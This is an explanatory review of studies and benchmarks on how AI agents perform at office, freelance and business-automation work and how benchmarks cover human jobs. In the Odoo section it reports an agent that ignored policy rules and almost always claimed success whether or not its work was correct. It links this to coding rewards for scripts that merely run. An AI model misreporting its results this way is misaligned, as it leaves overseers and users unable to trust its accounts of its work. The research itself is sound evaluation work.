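Ivanov and colleagues describe four ways the agent failed. In one scenario, the agent understood that company policy allowed orders only from American vendors, but it wrote code that did not apply the rule. Odoo stores each vendor's country, but the agent's script instead checked whether the vendor's name contained "American", "Northern", "Catalyst" or certain other words. The script would accept a hypothetical Canadian firm called Northern Timber and might reject a Texan one called Lone Star Timber.

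In another scenario, the agent wrote sensible code but misunderstood the company. It had to scrap electronic boards with condensation damage, and it assumed that damp boards must be in a fridge. It searched Odoo for a storage location with that name, found nothing, and concluded that someone had already thrown the boards away, when they were in the warehouse with all the others.

The agent also ignored some rules completely. It split an employee's holiday into separate periods although the policy required consecutive days. In purchasing tasks, it sometimes looked up the required margin or delivery time correctly but did not use it when deciding.

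The last failure was overconfidence. The agent almost always reported success, whether or not its solution was correct. Ivanov and colleagues attribute this to the feedback it received. If a script contains a wrong field name, Odoo returns an error, and the agent can fix the script. But an order from a foreign vendor is a valid record, so Odoo accepts it. In the chair example, Odoo would presumably also accept parts costing $240 a chair, although the margin would then be only 20%.

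They suggest that training on code may make this worse. A coding agent gets frequent rewards when its tests pass and its scripts run, so it may learn to treat a script that runs as a finished task. They did not compare models with different training to test this. The coding practice that Mehta and colleagues gave Kimi K2.7 Code seemed to have the opposite effect, perhaps because the reward depended on hidden tests rather than on whether a script ran.

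Ivanov and colleagues consider the failures largely unrelated to raw coding ability, but the vendor filter is a doubtful example of this. A careful programmer would have looked for a country field before searching names for clues. Whether the mistake was poor coding or poor judgement depends on how broadly we define coding skill. The study is better evidence of how such agents fail than of how often, because it doesn't count each type of failure and covers only one fictional company and two models from 2025.

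### Office failures without programming

Agents still fail at this kind of work when they don't have to write scripts. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, tested models as customer support agents for a simulated online shop that sells computer parts. The agents had ready-made tools for finding and updating customers, products, orders and support tickets. From the failures on 150 tasks, Ritchie and colleagues derived five levels of ability:

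| Level | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| 1. Tool use | The agent looked for high-priority tickets but entered "high" as the ticket's status |
| 2. Planning | The agent entered a product's name where the tool needed its ID, instead of looking up the ID first |
| 3. Adaptability | A search for "Vortex Labs" found nothing because the database had "VortexLabs", so the agent reported that the shop did not sell the product |
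| 4. Groundedness | The agent searched for orders from August 2024 when the task specified August 2025 |
| 5. Common sense | A customer wanted a refund after a package had arrived, but the agent did not recognise this as a return |

The weakest models failed mostly at tool use and planning, while the strongest failed mostly at groundedness and common sense. GPT-5.2 completed the most tasks, 61%, compared with 57% for GPT-5 and 40% for Gemini 3 Pro.

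Tool use is the level closest to programming, because the agent has to choose a function and give it the right values. Coding practice might therefore help a weak agent make valid calls but do little for a strong agent that misreads a customer's message. This fits the earlier example in which practice helped only with the ability that was limiting the agent.

However, part of this order arises because early failures hide later ones. An agent that can't find a ticket can't misunderstand it, so weak models will show few common-sense failures even if their common sense is poor. Ritchie and colleagues note that the levels overlap, and they leave counting the failures at each level to future work. GPT-5.2 failed nearly 60 of the 150 tasks, but without that count we can't tell how many failures involved common sense. The researchers work for Surge AI, which also built the test environment.

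### Do the best coding models lead elsewhere?

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 paid freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation, data analysis and software development (Epoch AI, *Remote Labor Index*). The projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total. Human judges compare each agent's work with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good.

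Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results for three models in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. The researchers added a tool for viewing and clicking on the screen. The public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench lists the same models in the same two coding agents:

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% | 6.3% |
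| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 8.3% |

GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 perform equally well on command-line tasks, but Fable 5 completed about 38 of the 240 freelance projects to a professional standard and GPT-5.5 completed 15. A rough 95% interval for this gap is 4 to 15 percentage points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Opus 4.8 scored below GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench and completed five more freelance projects, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

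The Center for AI Safety allowed $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other two models, because Fable 5 costs more per token. The larger budget may explain some of Fable 5's lead. Coding could also contribute to the results, since some of the available design programs, such as OpenSCAD, build 3D objects from scripts. The comparison shows only that models with equal scores on a coding test can get very different results on freelance work.

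Business automation seems closer to coding. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) contains tasks based on real workflows at Zapier, which connects business applications. One task might involve a customer database, an inbox and a calendar. The agent has to discover which API requests each application accepts, follow a policy document and write the correct data to every application.

Artificial Analysis, a company that runs benchmarks independently of model developers, uses 657 of these tasks in 40 simulated applications (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On its leaderboard, *AutomationBench-AA*, Gemini 4 Neon leads with 79.3%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 77.8%. On the company's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* leaderboard, Kimi K3.1 Pro leads with 67.2%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%.

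The two tests have different leaders, but Gemini 4 Carbon is second on both. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has only 66 tasks, so the two-point gap between Kimi and Gemini is little more than one task. Models at the top of a coding test seem to be good candidates for business automation, but small differences between their coding scores are not a reliable way to choose among them.

On the business tasks, Gemini 4 Neon completed 94% of the objectives when broken rules did not count, so it lost most of its points by violating the company's rules. An agent with this score can already find the right applications and write data to them. This suggests that these models are limited mainly by failures to follow rules, similar to the ignored policies in Odoo.

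Agents also did much worse on finance tasks. When Artificial Analysis launched the test, they completed about half as large a share of the objectives in finance as in customer support and operations. All the tasks use the same kind of API request, so differences in coding skill would not by themselves explain this gap. But finance tasks might need more requests or more complicated scripts, and the overall figures can't rule that out.

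### How much human work the benchmarks cover

Most agentic benchmarks test software work, so it is hard to find out what agents need in other fields. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) measured this imbalance in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* by comparing 43 agentic benchmarks, which contain 72,342 tasks, with O\*NET, a US government database that describes the work done in 1,016 occupations.

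A language model matched a sample of about 10,000 tasks to the database. For example, it might match a task about accounting entries to the work of accountants and to the activity of analysing data. Two people checked 90 of these matches, and the agreement was about 90%.

Together, the benchmarks covered 13 of O\*NET's 23 job families (56.5%) and 35 of its 41 general work activities (85.4%). GDPval, the broadest single benchmark, covered 11 job families, and SWE-bench covered three.

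Even these figures overstate coverage, because a single matching task is enough for a job family to count as covered. The number of tasks shows the imbalance better. Software and mathematical occupations account for 7.6% of US employment but receive far more tasks than any other field. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, a summary of the research, reports 8,622, compared with 3,186 for office and administrative support. Software and mathematical occupations employ 5.2 million people and office and administrative support 18.2 million, so the former have more than nine times as many test tasks per worker.

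Physical work, which these agents can't do, doesn't fully explain the gap. Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management tasks and 70% of legal tasks are digital, yet management accounts for 1.4% of the benchmark examples and law for 0.3%. They attribute the imbalance to convenience, since it is easier to write tests for work with clear instructions and answers a program can check. The benchmarks also give little coverage to interacting with other people, which nearly every job requires.

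Estimates of coverage depend heavily on the method. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) matched 452 public benchmarks of all kinds to the same 41 activities and found coverage for only 24. The other 17 were physical or managerial. Some matches are also very loose. The benchmarks for assisting and caring for others include MMLU and TruthfulQA, which are question-answering tests that involve no caregiving. Developing objectives and strategies has only two benchmarks, one of which is an exam for lawyers.

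Wang and colleagues also tried to compare how complex a task agents can handle in each field. They divided records of agents' work into small meaningful steps, such as changing the fonts in a presentation, and counted the steps in each task. They defined an agent's autonomy as the highest number of steps at which its success rate reaches a chosen level. For example, if an agent succeeded at 95% of two-step tasks, 85% of four-step tasks and 60% of six-step tasks, its autonomy at a required rate of 80% would be four steps.

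Agents' success in software engineering fell sharply as tasks became more complex, and they could handle more complex tasks in design than in software. This is surprising if their ability in other fields comes from their ability in software. However, the records came from different models and harnesses, so the fields are not strictly comparable. Very few tasks in fields outside computing, business and office work had more than six steps, so how agents handle long tasks in those other fields is mostly unknown.

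### How long a task agents can do in each field

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, compares models by their time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human professional takes, that a model completes half the time. Its formula for the chance of success on a task is

S(β · log₂(h/t)),

where S is again the function 1/(1 + e^−x), h is the model's time horizon, t is the time a person needs, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR found an average β of about 0.6 on its own software and research tasks. At that value, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

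METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied this method to nine benchmarks from several fields. The best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, science questions and mathematics contests, but their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on desktop and web tasks. By this measure, software was closer to the science and mathematics tests than to agent work on a screen.

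Poor mouse control might explain part of the gap, because inaccurate clicks accounted for 75% of the failures in the original OSWorld study. METR notes that mouse control may not explain the results on WebArena, where agents could read the underlying text of web pages. A shortage of suitable training might also have contributed, but the comparison can't separate the possible causes.

Horizons for screen work were nevertheless growing about as fast as those for software. A horizon 50 times shorter than another needs 5.6 doublings to reach the other's present level. At four months per doubling, that takes about 23 months, which agrees with METR's estimate that screen work was roughly two years behind.

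The same calculation would fail for driving. METR found that Tesla's driving system took about 20 months to double its distance or time between failures, while a horizon that doubles every four months grows by a factor of 32 in that period. A forecast based on coding progress would therefore greatly overstate progress in driving, and adding a fixed delay could not correct it.

Desktop scores have since risen a great deal. OpenAI reports 75.0% for GPT-5.4 on OSWorld-Verified, compared with 72.4% for people. The test consists of short tasks, so this result doesn't show that the model can do long jobs on a computer as well as a person can.

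Time horizons for screen work are also sensitive to the test setup. If all the desktop tasks took a person the same time and β was 0.6, GPT-5.3-Codex's score of 64.7% would imply a horizon of 2.0 times the task length, and the 74.0% it achieved with sharper screenshots would imply 3.3 times. The change in image settings would have lengthened the model's horizon by about two thirds, with no change in its coding skill.

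Time horizons may not work at all in other fields, because they have a clear meaning only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. When the Center for AI Safety tried to estimate horizons from the Remote Labor Index, models' success rate didn't fall on projects that had taken people longer and, if anything, rose slightly. Models failed at some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours.

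METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still relies mainly on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. It also compares a model to someone new to the job, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do what an experienced employee does in a day.

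### What this means for forecasts and tests

If agents succeed mainly because of coding skill, we can use software benchmarks to forecast how well they will do in other fields. A model that was weak at code would be a weak agent even if it knew the field well, so a company looking for a bookkeeping agent could rule out models with poor coding scores without testing them on invoices. Forecasters could use progress in coding to estimate when agents would improve at other work.

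Such forecasts could also work for a while if a common cause raised all the scores, but the relationship between the scores could change when a developer changes its priorities. GPT-5.3-Codex made no gain on GDPval and GPT-5.4 made a large one, whereas someone forecasting from Terminal-Bench would have expected a large gain from GPT-5.3-Codex and a small loss from GPT-5.4.

If coding is not the main way agents succeed in other fields, each field needs its own tests. Coding scores would overrate an agent whose scripts run perfectly but buy from the wrong vendors, and underrate one that writes poor scripts but makes good business decisions when it has suitable tools. GPT-5 in Odoo may have been an agent of the second kind. The gain in software repair after office training suggests that tests of office work may also help in assessing software agents.

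Artificial Analysis already publishes separate indexes for finance, law, medicine, economics, engineering and business operations. Only the engineering index includes coding tests. The others combine tests on knowledge, long documents and business tasks.

Tests outside software are often harder to score. A program can check whether a software repair works, but it can't easily judge an architect's drawing. In one Remote Labor Index project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but the 3D model it built was malformed. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice the problem.

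When the Center for AI Safety used an AI agent as the judge, it ranked the models well but was too lenient. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.3%. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. The AI judge had to operate the same professional software as the agents it was judging, so it probably had some of the same weaknesses. Until AI judges improve, people will have to inspect such work to determine its actual quality.

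Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents, a test of professional services work. They expect progress on all three to correlate with real usefulness. But the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, so an agent could do well on them without being able to do a whole job, where much of the work is finding out what needs doing.
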